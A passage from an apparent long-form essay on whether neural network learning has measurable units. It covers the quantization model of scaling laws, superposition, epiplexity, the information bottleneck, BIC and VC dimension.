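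To get a scaling law for model size, Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum takes up C parameters. A model with N parameters then holds about N/C quanta, and the loss falls as N^−α. For data, they assume that a model learns a quantum once the training set contains at least τ examples that use it. The kth quantum comes up about Dp_k times in D examples. Setting this equal to τ shows that the number of quanta learned grows as D^(1/(α+1)), so the loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

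Suppose again that α is 1 and that the threshold is 100 examples. The tenth quantum comes up once in about 164 predictions, so learning it takes about 16,000 examples in total. The hundredth takes 1.6 million. Learning ten times as many quanta therefore takes a hundred times more data, and the exponent for data is 1/2. The same exponent applies to training steps if the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency.

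### A dataset with quanta built in

To see whether real networks can behave this way, Michaud and colleagues created a dataset of 500 subtasks called multitask sparse parity. Each input is a string of 0s and 1s. The first 500 digits contain a single 1, which indicates the subtask, and 100 random digits follow. Every subtask has its own three positions among those 100, and the right answer is whether they hold an odd or even number of 1s. Some subtasks appear more often than others, following the power law with α = 0.4.

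They trained small networks, with 10 to 500 artificial neurons in one hidden layer, on up to five million examples. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped. These drops came roughly in order of how frequent the subtasks were in the data, and the average loss fell smoothly. So discrete skills can produce a power law, at least in data designed to contain them.

The exponents did not match the theory very well. The predicted exponent for training steps was 0.29 and the measured one was 0.45, partly because networks learned the rare subtasks sooner than expected from their frequencies. When the researchers varied α, the measured exponent for parameters was below α when α was small and above it when α was large.

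### Looking for quanta in language models

Michaud and colleagues then measured the loss of Pythia, a family of language models from EleutherAI, on about ten million tokens. For the six smallest of the seven models, the loss fell as a power of model size with exponent α = 0.083. They left out the largest because it did not fit the curve. If the theory is right, an α this small means there are a great many rare quanta. A model with the million most used quanta would still lack the one needed for about 30 per cent of predictions, and halving that share would take some 4,200 times as many quanta.

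On some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, as the theory predicts for a token that depends on one quantum. On most tokens it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues borrow terms from genetics, calling the first kind monogenic and the second, where several quanta each contribute a little, polygenic. This extension is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a smooth curve could come from many quanta or from none. The researchers acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation, and say that assuming everything a model learns is discrete is probably their riskiest assumption.

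Sudden gains are also ambiguous evidence for discrete skills. Michaud and colleagues had only one training run for each model size, so some of the drops could be noise. They also mention Rylan Schaeffer and others' suggestion that abilities appear suddenly because of how researchers score them. Suppose a model must get ten digits right to earn a mark. If its accuracy on each digit rises gradually from 80 to 95 per cent, its chance of a fully correct answer jumps from 11 to 60 per cent. Even a real jump may have a gradual cause. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), models slowly built up internal features while their performance stayed poor, then suddenly mastered the whole task.

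The most direct search for quanta used gradients. The gradient for a prediction lists how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss on it. If a model uses the same internal machinery for two predictions, their gradients should be similar. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly with more than 90 per cent confidence, and used a clustering algorithm to sort them into 400 groups by gradient similarity. Many groups, though not all, made sense. One contained predictions that continued a numerical sequence. Most groups contained predictions of the same token, usually for a shared reason.

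The sizes of the groups provide a second measurement of α. If the loss exponent of 0.083 reflects the frequencies of quanta, a log-log plot of group size against rank should have a slope of −1.08. The researchers measured about −1.24, with an uncertainty of 0.2 or more. When they tested the method on the parity data, where the correct slope was −1.4, they got about −1.1. With errors this large, the measurement is consistent with very different theories. For example, DeepMind's Chinchilla models have an exponent of about 0.34 in a fit that sets aside a constant part of the loss. That would imply a slope of −1.34, which is closer to the measured value than −1.08 is.

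### The same power laws without discrete skills

Some explanations of scaling laws, such as one proposed by Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan, rely on the geometry of the data and don't need a list of skills. A photograph has millions of pixels, but the photographs people take vary in far fewer ways, so they lie near a surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions. If a larger model approximates the right answer at more points on this surface, and its error is proportional to the distance between neighbouring points, then halving the error means halving that distance. This takes twice as many points on a line, four times as many on a flat sheet and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. The error therefore follows a power law, falling as N^(−1/d), where N is the number of points.

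Other explanations use the spectrum of the data. One can split the variation in a dataset into independent components, much as one splits a sound into frequencies, and rank them by strength. If the strength of the kth component is proportional to k^−(α+1) and a model captures the first n, the remaining error falls as n^−α. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, point out that kernel methods, a well-understood class of learning algorithms, give this exponent. The arithmetic is the same as for the quanta, but a component of variation need not be a skill.

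Liu and colleagues instead explain scaling laws through superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has neurons. They trained small networks to reproduce lists of 10,240 features. When superposition was weak, a network represented the most frequent features and ignored the rest, and the loss followed a power law only if the frequencies did, which matches the quanta result. When superposition was strong, the network represented all the features, but their directions overlapped, and this interference caused most of the loss. In a layer of width m, two directions typically overlap by about 1/√m, and the loss scales with the square of this, 1/m. Doubling the width therefore halves the loss, almost regardless of how often each feature occurs, unless a few features are far more common than the others.

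They checked this against four families of language models, with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. The part of the loss due to model size fell as width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. One of the families was Pythia, in which Michaud and colleagues had looked for quanta. The theory still begins with a list of features, but in it the network represents every feature to some degree, and represents them all more sharply as it grows.

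The theory's main weakness is that it covers only how a model represents words, not what its layers do with them. Liu and colleagues simply expect the loss from the layers' processing to fall at a similar rate. Liu's later essay *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* attributes this fall mainly to layers averaging out one another's errors, which also requires no discrete skills. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) extends the superposition theory from model size to training time.

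Power laws can also arise from relationships that aren't themselves power laws. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) describes training as a search in which a network must cross barriers to reach better solutions. Suppose the chance that a barrier is higher than h is e^(−ch), and the time to cross it is e^h. The chance that a crossing takes longer than t is then the chance that h exceeds ln t, which is t^(−c), a power law.

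Ari Brill's *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) is more conciliatory. It models data with percolation theory, the mathematics of how random links join points into clusters. Depending on how densely the points are linked, the data form either one connected manifold or many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law. The clusters behave like quanta, so Brill can derive the third hypothesis, which Michaud and colleagues had to assume. But his model suggests that networks learn the quanta gradually and in parallel, which weakens the claim that a network either has a quantum or lacks it.

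### Skills that depend on one another

Michaud and colleagues treated quanta as independent for simplicity and suggested that a hierarchy might be more realistic. Michaud has since co-authored two papers that give good reasons to doubt that quanta are independent.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained on two parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. If the tasks did not affect each other, the rare one should take about ten times as long to learn. It took only about twice as long, and the network made rapid progress on it only after it had finished learning the common one. The researchers call this the domino effect and attribute it to commonly used optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient before each step. While the common task's gradient is large, it determines the direction in which most parameters move. Once it shrinks,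 the rare task's gradient determines the direction instead, and the rescaling lets the network learn that task quickly despite its low frequency.

In the extreme case, each new skill takes the same time to learn, however rare it is. The exponent for training steps is then α instead of α/(α+1). In experiments on multitask sparse parity, the best-performing settings of Adam gave exponents between these two values.

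Dependence between skills can matter much more than this. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) gave networks four subtasks that each required the parity of four digits, and a fifth that required the parity of all sixteen. With equal numbers of examples of all five, 27 of 40 networks learned the combined subtask within two billion examples. None of the 40 networks trained on the combined subtask alone did. Networks probably learn the four small parities first and then combine them, which is far easier than finding the right rule for sixteen digits directly. Networks with two hidden layers learned the combined subtask much faster than those with one, which is consistent with this explanation.

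All five subtasks were equally common in this experiment, but the networks learned the four simple ones first, so frequency alone cannot determine the order of learning. Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and note that people train specialised models successfully on narrow data, so the effect may be weaker in practice.

They also tested whether skills occupy separate parts of a network. They trained networks on two families of parity subtasks and then removed neurons, starting with those that mattered least to the first family. Even after they removed as many as they could without losing performance on the first family, a little further training often restored some performance on the second. The two were more entangled with some random seeds than with others. Additional training on the first family, with a penalty that pushed whole groups of weights towards zero, removed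 the second completely. So the skills could be separated, but in many networks this took extra training.

The results for a language model give less support to the idea that skills sit in particular neurons. Michaud and colleagues removed parts of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, to leave one specialised in Python code. After some further training, removing parts at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least important for Python. The test was fairly crude, and they caution that a better method of choosing which parts to remove might succeed. It also concerned neurons, and a quantum spread over many neurons could still be a distinct direction or circuit. But no one has shown that the model's skill at Python, or any part of it, is such a unit.

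### What a correct exponent proves

Matching a single exponent doesn't test the quantization model, because researchers infer α from the loss curve itself. A test needs a second exponent, most obviously the one for data, which under the model should be α/(α+1). For Chinchilla, the parameter exponent α is 0.34, so the data exponent should be 0.25. According to Liu and colleagues, the original fit gave 0.28, but a later analysis of the same data gave 0.37, which is inconsistent with the formula because it is larger than the parameter exponent. In 2023, Michaud's group compared exponents from many earlier studies and found them too messy to settle the question.

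A wrong exponent doesn't refute the theory either. In the parity experiments, the researchers built the quanta in, and the exponents still missed their predicted values. The optimiser, the point at which training stops and the way skills interfere all affect the exponent, so it is weak evidence for or against the theory.

A theory of quanta therefore needs a second kind of measurement, as chemists did to choose between HO and H2O. Clustering gradients was a sensible attempt, but the method would have to become much more precise to distinguish between theories. Word frequencies already present a difficulty, because they follow a power law with an exponent close to 1, which corresponds to α = 0. If the frequencies of quanta followed the same law, the model would predict that the loss hardly improves with size. *Physics of Skill Learning* describes a toy model with overlapping skills that gives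 α = 0.34 for the same frequencies, which happens to match the Chinchilla figure.

The idea can be useful even if quanta don't exist. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a scaling law for training several times on a limited amount of text. Repeating a text doesn't add rare skills missing from it, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much distinct text there is. The derivation assumes only that model size and data can each limit the number of quanta learned, and doesn't require identifying individual quanta.

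### Quanta and the four tests

Quanta are defined as indivisible, but the experiments give little support for this. The sixteen-digit parity skill is made from four simpler ones, which are presumably made from still simpler steps. To show that a quantum stays whole, researchers would have to follow it through further training, or from a small model to a larger one, and find it intact. Michaud and colleagues concede that scaling might instead completely change what networks learn.

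The second hypothesis implies that the same quanta recur in models of every size. Studies of particular circuits provide some evidence for this. For example, other researchers have found induction heads, which continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text, in many language models. The gradient method has produced no comparable evidence. Michaud and colleagues applied it to the smallest Pythia model and to a model trained on children's stories, but they did not match the groups between the two.

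Counting is as much of a problem as it was for sparse autoencoders. In the theory, quanta form a list, but the researchers chose how many groups the clustering algorithm would make, and they say the right number is unclear in advance. They also have no measured value for C, the number of parameters a quantum takes up. With a reliable value, one could divide a model's size by C and compare the result with the number of groups.

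Quanta have a better rule of combination than features do. The rule is addition, and it connects the parts to the loss of the whole model, which researchers can measure. Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers could even use the rule to forecast when a new ability will appear, if they could estimate how often the relevant skill would help with predictions in the training text. But the rule assumes that skills contribute independently, and on the sixteen-digit task that assumption would have given the wrong forecast. Networks learned the combined subtask from a dataset where it made up a fifth of the examples, but not from one where it made up all of them.

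## The bit, and what information theory would have to add

The quantization model is meant to explain why a model's loss falls, and loss already has a well-defined unit, the bit. Claude Shannon founded information theory on it in 1948, and engineers use it to work out how far they can compress a file and how fast they can send one over a noisy line. But nothing consists of bits in the way that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen. The same recording can take up a billion bits on one disk and half as many on another, with nothing lost, if the second copy is compressed better. Information theory began with a unit of measurement and never needed a constituent, which makes it a more encouraging precedent for AI than chemistry, although Shannon's measure of information does not measure learning.

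### Entropy and code length

An unlikely outcome tells you more than a likely one. Shannon gave an outcome of probability P a value of log₂(1/P) bits, so halving the probability adds one bit. The entropy of a source is the average value of its outcomes:

$$H(X) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log_2\frac{1}{P(x)}$$

Each side of a fair coin has probability 1/2 and a value of 1 bit, so the entropy is 1 bit per toss. If a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, heads has a value of 0.15 bits and tails has a value of 3.32 bits. The entropy is the average, 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits per toss.

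Shannon proved that no code can record the tosses in fewer bits than this on average, and that codes for long sequences can get as close to it as you like. For the biased coin, a simple code writes two heads as 0, heads then tails as 10, tails then heads as 110 and two tails as 111. It averages 1.29 bits per pair, or about 0.65 per toss, and codes for longer sequences can use fewer bits per toss.

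A language model's loss on a word is the same logarithm, applied to the probability the model gave that word. Programmers mostly use natural logarithms, so they divide by 0.693 to get bits. If the model gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2, the losses are 1, 2, 3 and 1 bits, and a sender could transmit the words in about 7 bits. This works because the receiver runs an identical copy of the model, so both sides have the same probabilities before each word and can agree on short codes for the likely ones.

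Conversely, a compressor that writes a text in 7 bits in effect gives it a probability of 2⁻⁷, or 1/128, which is the product of the four probabilities above. Prediction and compression are therefore the same task. Wrong beliefs add bits. Someone who treats the 90/10 coin as fair uses an average of 1 bit per toss instead of 0.47, the lowest average possible, and someone who has the bias backwards uses 3.0. Text also has a minimum, its entropy, and the constant term in the scaling laws researchers fit to loss is an estimate of it.

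Some researchers build the whole subject on this equivalence. In *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026) call compression a universal principle and interpret the layers of a network as successive steps of compression. Their principle, like those of Poggio and Gabrieli, does not specify any parts.

### What the bit leaves out

The loss measures what a model still cannot predict, not what it has learned. Randomly shuffling the pixels of a photograph makes it much harder to compress, but a network trained on a million shuffled photographs would learn little beyond how common each colour is. A network trained on random noise, which has the highest entropy of all, would learn nothing.

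Andrey Kolmogorov's measure of information, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, has the same drawback. This length is tiny for "01" repeated a million times and largest for strings with no pattern.

Pseudorandom generators cause a different problem. These are programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses. "Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. If the seed has 256 bits and the output a million, the output's entropy is at most 256 bits, because there are at most 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs. An observer with unlimited time could check every seed against the start of the string and then predict the rest, but to anyone with a real computer the string looks like a million coin tosses. Cryptographers believe that such generators exist,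 but nobody has proved it.

Shannon's theory also implies that computation cannot create information. The mutual information between two things is how much knowing one lowers the entropy of the other. If a friend reports the result of a fair coin toss and is right 90 per cent of the time, your uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so the report carries 0.53 bits about the toss. Nothing you do to the report afterwards can raise that figure, a rule called the data processing inequality.

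The rule seems to fail in machine learning. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. The rules of chess and the training algorithm are both short, but the trained network takes megabytes to store and plays at a superhuman level, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. Developers also improve language models by training them on synthetic data, which is text generated by another model. By the same reasoning, this text should add nothing to what that model and its source material already contained.

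The theorem is correct, but it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power that can work out every consequence of the rules. Such an observer would have nothing more to learn about chess once it knew the rules, so AlphaZero's training would be unnecessary.

### Minimum description length

One repair separates the regularities in data from the noise. The minimum description length principle, which the statistician Jorma Rissanen developed, tells a researcher to choose the model that gives the shortest total description, counting the model as well as the data:

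$$L(x) = \min_{H}\left\{L(H) + \log_2 \frac{1}{P(x \mid H)}\right\}$$

L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the model H, and the other term is the number needed to encode the data once the receiver has the model. Take 1,000 tosses of the biased coin, of which 900 are heads. A model that treats the coin as fair takes almost no space, but the data then take 1,000 bits. Stating the bias to three decimal places takes about 10 bits and reduces the data to 469, for a total of 479. Storing the whole sequence in the model means the data need no further bits, but the model then takes 1,000. With only ten tosses, nine of them heads, the total would be about 15 bits with the bias and 10 without it, so the principle selects the fair-coin model until there are enough tosses that stating the bias saves more bits than it takes.

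The best description of the 1,000 tosses has 10 bits of structure and 469 bits of noise, and the 10 bits are much closer to what we mean by the amount learned. Counting bits this way would also expose a dictionary like the lookup table that satisfies Atom Theory's two criteria, because the dictionary's own length would count against it.

A neural network's description length is hard to determine. Writing out every parameter greatly overstates it, and statisticians have other measures of complexity, such as the learning coefficient. The principle in its usual form also ignores computing time. For example, the shortest description of a pseudorandom string is its generator plus the seed, even if no one could ever recover the seed from the string.

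### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put the observer into the definition. They start from a set 𝒱 of prediction rules that the observer is able to use. The 𝒱-entropy of Y is the lowest average loss that any rule in the set achieves when predicting Y, and the usable information that X provides about Y is the reduction in that loss when the rule can also look at X:

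$$\text{usable information} \;=\; \underbrace{H_{\mathcal V}(Y)}_{\text{best loss without } X} \;-\; \underbrace{H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)}_{\text{best loss with } X}$$

If 𝒱 contains every possible rule, this is Shannon's mutual information. With a smaller set, the value can be very different. Suppose we toss two fair coins and let Y record whether they differ. The coins determine Y, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But an observer who can only add up separate evidence from each coin gets 0 bits, because neither coin alone helps predict Y. If someone adds a third column to the data for whether the coins differ, the same observer gets the full bit. That column can be computed from the other two, so processing has created usable information.

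Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text, but a reader without the key can use almost none of it. They also show that usable information can be asymmetric. Cryptographers rely on functions that are easy to compute but very hard to reverse. The input of such a function provides a great deal of usable information about the output, while the output provides little about the input.

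This measure is easier to estimate than Shannon's. Estimates from one popular estimator of mutual information can never exceed the logarithm of the number of examples in a batch, so a batch of 1,024 gives at most 10 bits, even if the true value is higher. For usable information, Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that typically shrinks with the square root of the sample size, as long as the set of rules is not too complex. For an observer restricted to certain linear rules, usable information equals the variance of the data multiplied by R², the score that Atom Theory calls faithfulness.

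Researchers have begun to use the measure as a common scale. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses it to compare networks, partly because mutual information would allow an arbitrarily complex translation from one network's activations to the other's. The measure is an average, and its value on a single example can be negative. According to *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), a negative value indicates that the model would have done better to ignore the input.

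Finzi and colleagues object that the set 𝒱 limits how long a prediction rule takes to run but not how long it takes to find, so the best rule may be one that no feasible training run would reach. They also object that 𝒱-entropy, like Shannon's, measures only what remains unpredictable, not how much an observer had to learn to predict the rest.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues combine a time limit with minimum description length. They consider every program P that can generate data and calculate probabilities within a time T, and choose the one that gives the shortest total description:

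$$P^{*} = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T}\left\{|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

The length of this best program, |P*|, is the epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity") of the data. The expected number of bits needed to encode the data with this program is the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the information in the data that an observer with that much computing time can learn, and time-bounded entropy measures the information that looks random to that observer.

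The definition handles random and pseudorandom data well. Coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the best program just gives every string the same probability. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a pseudorandom generator has nearly the same entropy and epiplexity as real coin tosses for an observer limited to efficient algorithms. A deterministic program can therefore turn 256 bits of time-bounded entropy into nearly a million.

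Nobody can search through all programs, so the researchers use neural networks and estimate how much information training puts into them. Their simpler method uses only the loss curve. Suppose the loss averages 6 bits per token over the first million tokens of training, 4 over the second million and 3 over the third, where it levels off. The excess over the final loss is 3 million bits for the first million tokens, 1 million for the second and zero for the third, so the estimate is 4 million bits. The estimate is low for random data, because the loss never falls, and for very simple data, because the loss falls at once.

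Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this method isn't rigorous. A stricter one trains a second network on data that the first generates and adds up the bits needed to transmit those data. The two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order, but the simpler estimate is typically several times larger, so the measurements are still rough even though the unit is exact. Perrin's two ways of estimating the number of atoms in a gram of hydrogen agreed much more closely.

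The loss-curve method also gives a formula for data that follow a scaling law: if the loss falls as D^−β, where D is the number of training tokens, and computing power is not a constraint, the epiplexity of a dataset grows as its size to the power 1 − β. The two published values of β for DeepMind's Chinchilla models, 0.28 and 0.37, imply that ten times as much text contains about 5.2 or 4.3 times as much learnable structure, respectively.

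### Cellular automata, chess and text

The clearest experiments use cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off and that change step by step according to a fixed rule about neighbouring cells. Finzi and colleagues gave language models random starting rows of 64 cells and trained them to predict the row 48 steps later. They compared three rules that are almost equally simple to write down:

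| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | High | Low |
| 54 | Complex, partly predictable | Medium | High |

The loss soon reached its minimum with rule 15, did not fall with rule 30, and kept falling slowly with rule 54 as training continued. All three datasets came from a short program and random starting rows, so one could not tell from their origins how differently they would behave in training.

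The order of the data matters too, and the order that gives a lower loss doesn't always teach a model more. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written with either the moves or the final position first. Working out plausible moves from a final position takes more understanding of the game than working out the position from the moves, which is routine. Putting the position first gave a higher loss but also a higher epiplexity. After further training on two new tasks, models trained on either order solved chess puzzles about equally well, but those trained with the position first were clearly better at judging which side had the advantage.

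They also compared text, chess games and small images under the same computing budget. Text had the most epiplexity and images the least, and over 99 per cent of the information in the images was unpredictable detail. This may help explain why training on text carries over to so many other tasks. However, in a larger estimate from published scaling laws, the epiplexity of images rose substantially when a learned code replaced the raw pixels, so the measure depends on both the data and its encoding.

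There is still little evidence that epiplexity predicts useful learning. Apart from chess, the main example is a method for choosing training text that improved a 1.3-billion-parameter model's results on other tasks and also raised estimated epiplexity. But that method favours text on which the loss is falling quickly, which is close to what the estimate measures. Finzi and colleagues emphasise that high epiplexity does not guarantee good performance on any particular task, because a model can learn a lot of structure that is irrelevant to that task.

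### Why an observer needs gliders

Conway's Game of Life is a two-dimensional cellular automaton with a very short rule. Some patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid while keeping their shape. An observer with enough computing time can predict the grid by applying the rule repeatedly and doesn't need the concept of a glider. An observer with less time is better off learning the common patterns, their speeds and what happens when they collide. A program that describes all this is longer than the rule, so the observer with less time has more to learn.

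Finzi and colleagues tested this with rule 54. As they increased the computing budget, the estimated epiplexity first rose, presumably because the models learned more patterns. Beyond a certain budget, a model that worked through the intermediate steps became the better choice, and the estimate dropped sharply. They consider this case unusual because few natural datasets have a short rule within reach of any feasible computer.

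A glider is a good unit of analysis because it stays whole, recurs and can be counted, but whether an observer needs it depends on how much computing time they have. The experiment also suggests that Anderson's higher-level laws are needed by observers who don't have enough computing time to work everything out from the basic rule. If features or skills are like gliders, researchers might reasonably use them to explain a network without expecting every observer to need the same ones.

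### The information bottleneck

The best-known attempt to apply Shannon's theory to deep learning left the observer out. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, took a whole layer as their unit of analysis and considered the meaning of any single neuron practically irrelevant. They followed two quantities during training, the layer's mutual information with the input and with the correct answer. A good layer, on their account, discards as much as possible about the input X while keeping what helps to predict the answer Y. If T is the layer's activations, it minimises

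$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

where β sets how much prediction matters relative to compression. This trade-off is the information bottleneck, which Tishby had proposed with others in 1999.

Their networks had up to seven small hidden layers and learned to classify 4,096 patterns of twelve binary digits. To calculate the mutual information, the researchers sorted each neuron's activation, a number between −1 and 1, into 30 equal bins. Training appeared to have two phases. In a short fitting phase the layers gained information about the answer, and in a much longer compression phase they lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to random fluctuations from training on small batches of data, and believed it largely explained why deep networks do well on examples they have not seen.

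In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), an updated version of a 2018 conference paper, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues argue that none of the three claims holds in general. They reproduced the original result with the original code, then changed the function that each artificial neuron applies to its input. The original networks used tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1. When they replaced it with ReLU, a very common function that sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the compression phase disappeared.

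As training increases a single tanh neuron's weights, its activations pile up near −1 and 1. Nearly all of them fall in the two outermost bins, and a choice between two equally likely bins carries only 1 bit. ReLU activations have no upper limit, so they spread over more bins as the weights grow. The compression therefore came from the shape of the activation function and the placement of the bins.

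The bins are the deeper problem. If a network's output is an exact function of a continuous input, the mutual information between them is generally infinite. With 4,096 equally likely input patterns, it would stay at 12 bits throughout training for any layer that gives each pattern different activations. The value changes only if the activations are rounded into bins, and the network doesn't round them that way. Saxe and colleagues also describe networks that compute identical outputs but get different values of mutual information, so mutual information can't provide a common scale for comparing designs.

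Their other experiments removed the random sampling and still showed similar compression. Some networks also generalised without compressing, and others did the reverse. Part of the original idea survives, because when some of the input was irrelevant to the task, the networks did lose information about it. However, they lost it while learning the rest of the input, not in a later phase.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby anticipated some of this. They noted that mutual information cannot distinguish simple functions from complicated ones without noise, and recommended adding a little. If one defends the bins as a model of an observer who reads activations with limited precision, the result depends on that precision, and a theory of learning would have to justify the choice. An advantage of Xu and colleagues' definition is that anyone who uses it has to specify the observer first.

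### A periodic table of methods

The bottleneck has had more success as a way of designing algorithms. Abdelaleem, Nemenman and Martini (2025), in *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck*, use it to derive many existing methods for reducing complicated data to a few numbers. A researcher draws one diagram of what to compress and another of what the compressed version should be able to reconstruct. The loss follows from the two diagrams:

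$$L = I_{\text{encoder}} - \beta\, I_{\text{decoder}}$$

Training minimises the information that the compressed version keeps and maximises the information it provides about the things to reconstruct. Compressing an image and reconstructing the same image gives a standard method called the variational autoencoder. Reconstructing a label instead gives a version of the original bottleneck. With further assumptions, the framework also covers CLIP, which matches pictures with captions.

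The Emory physicists used it to design a new method for paired data, which compresses each member of a pair separately so that the two results carry as much information as possible about each other. They tested it on pairs of handwritten digits, one rotated and resized and the other on a noisy background, without giving the networks the digit labels. A simple classifier identified the noisy digits from the compressed versions with 97.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 96.3 per cent for the variational autoencoder and 90.8 per cent for the raw pixels. The new method also benefited more from extra data. Ten times as many examples cut its errors to about 45 per cent of their previous level, compared with 64 per cent for the autoencoder.

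In eScienceCommons' *'Periodic table' for AI methods aims to drive innovation* (2026), Nemenman calls the result a kind of periodic table, in which a method's place depends on the information that its loss keeps or discards. The comparison fits in one respect, because the table had room for a method that nobody had tried. But Mendeleev's gaps were predictions about nature, and gallium might not have existed. Anyone can fill a gap in a table of loss functions by writing down the loss, and the only open question is how well it works. Microsoft's *A periodic table for machine learning* describes a rival table, by researchers at MIT, Microsoft and Google, that organises methods by how they learn relationships between data points and has also led to a new method. It would be strange for elements to have two useful tables built on different principles, but it is normal for tools.

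The framework has the measurement problem too. The programs replace each mutual information term with an approximation that a neural network can compute. Abdelaleem and colleagues warn readers not to cancel two terms that look identical, because the approximations behind them differ. They also note that for methods without randomness, the information to be compressed is nominally infinite, so in practice it is limited by how many numbers the compressed version contains. The methods still work, but the bits in the loss guide training and don't measure how much a network has learned.

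### Can the amount learned be independent of the observer?

Algorithmic information theorists have a measure of structure, called sophistication, that doesn't take computing time into account. It is roughly the length of the shortest description of a string's regularities, leaving out the random details. Sophistication is based on Kolmogorov complexity, which changes by at most a fixed constant when one switches programming language, so the choice of language hardly matters for long strings. However, a theorem of Gregory Chaitin's implies that nobody can prove that any particular string has a sophistication above a certain limit. According to Finzi and colleagues, this limit is often no more than a few thousand bits, while the largest AI models store terabytes.

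Some dependence on the observer seems unavoidable. A reader with the key can learn a great deal from an encrypted book, while a reader without it can learn nothing, so a measure that gave both readers the same number would be wrong about at least one. This need not rule out a unit. Speed also depends on the observer, but physicists can measure it in metres per second because they have rules for converting one observer's figure into another's.

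Information theorists have very few such rules for learning. They would first need to show that the differences between observers are as large as they seem. The proofs so far assume that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Even with that assumption, Finzi and colleagues can prove only that some data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. The base-2 logarithm of a trillion is about 40, so this guarantees very little structure. Estimates of epiplexity for real text grow far faster.

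Another difficulty is that time-bounded entropy doesn't add up the way Shannon entropy does. The Shannon entropy of two things together is the entropy of the first plus whatever the second adds once you know the first, and the order makes no difference. With a time limit, the order can matter. If you see two large primes first, you can easily predict their product, but if you see the product first, the primes are very hard to predict. A researcher therefore can't measure what a model would learn from two datasets separately and add the results.

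The choice of reference computer could matter more than it does for Kolmogorov complexity, because one machine needs extra time to imitate another, and a program that finishes within the time limit on the first may exceed it on the second. Researchers could agree on a standard machine, training method and computing budget, much as chemists quote boiling points at a standard pressure. Converting measurements from one budget to another would still require a law. Finzi and colleagues prove that a larger budget never lengthens the total description of a dataset, but no comparable rule covers the learned part alone, which rose and then fell as the budget grew in the rule 54 experiment. A claim that a model has learned 4 million bits therefore means little without the budget and the method of measurement.

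## Parameter counts and what statistics would have to add

Statisticians measured a model's complexity by counting its free parameters, the numbers that are fitted to data, long before anyone estimated epiplexity. A straight line through a scatter of points has two, its slope and its height, and a cubic curve has four. A parameter is a constituent of the model, and for decades it was also the unit for measuring the model's complexity. Counting parameters works badly for neural networks, and the best-developed replacement can be a fraction.

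### The price of a parameter

Adding parameters to a curve never worsens its best fit to the data in hand, so a statistician who compared models by fit alone would always pick the largest. In 1978 Gideon Schwarz derived a charge for each parameter, in what statisticians now call the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). It selects the model with the lowest value of

$$n L_n(\hat w) + \frac{d}{2}\log n$$

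Here n is the number of examples, L_n is the average loss per example, ŵ is the best-fitting parameters and d is the number of parameters. Logarithms in this section are natural, and each parameter adds a penalty of half of log n.

The penalty for each parameter reflects how precisely the data can determine it. An estimate from n examples is typically off by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so 10,000 examples can distinguish about 100 values of a parameter. Specifying one of 100 values takes log 100, or 4.6, which is half of log 10,000. A cubic has two more parameters than a straight line, so its penalty is 9.2 larger, and BIC selects it only if it lowers the average loss by more than 0.00092 per example. With 100 examples, the penalty is only 4.6 larger, but the cubic has to lower the average loss by more than 0.046 per example.

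### VC dimension

The number of parameters depends on how one writes the model. The formula y = (a + b)x has two parameters but is no more flexible than y = ax. In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published work that led to a measure without this flaw, the VC dimension. It is the largest number of points to which a family of classifiers can give every possible combination of yes-or-no labels.

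A straight line can divide three points in a triangle into two classes in all eight possible ways. No set of four points allows this. For example, no line separates one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair. Lines in a plane therefore have a VC dimension of 3, which matches the three coefficients in the formula for a line. But a classifier that labels x positive whenever sin(wx) is positive has one parameter and an infinite VC dimension, because w can be chosen to match any labels on any number of suitably placed points.

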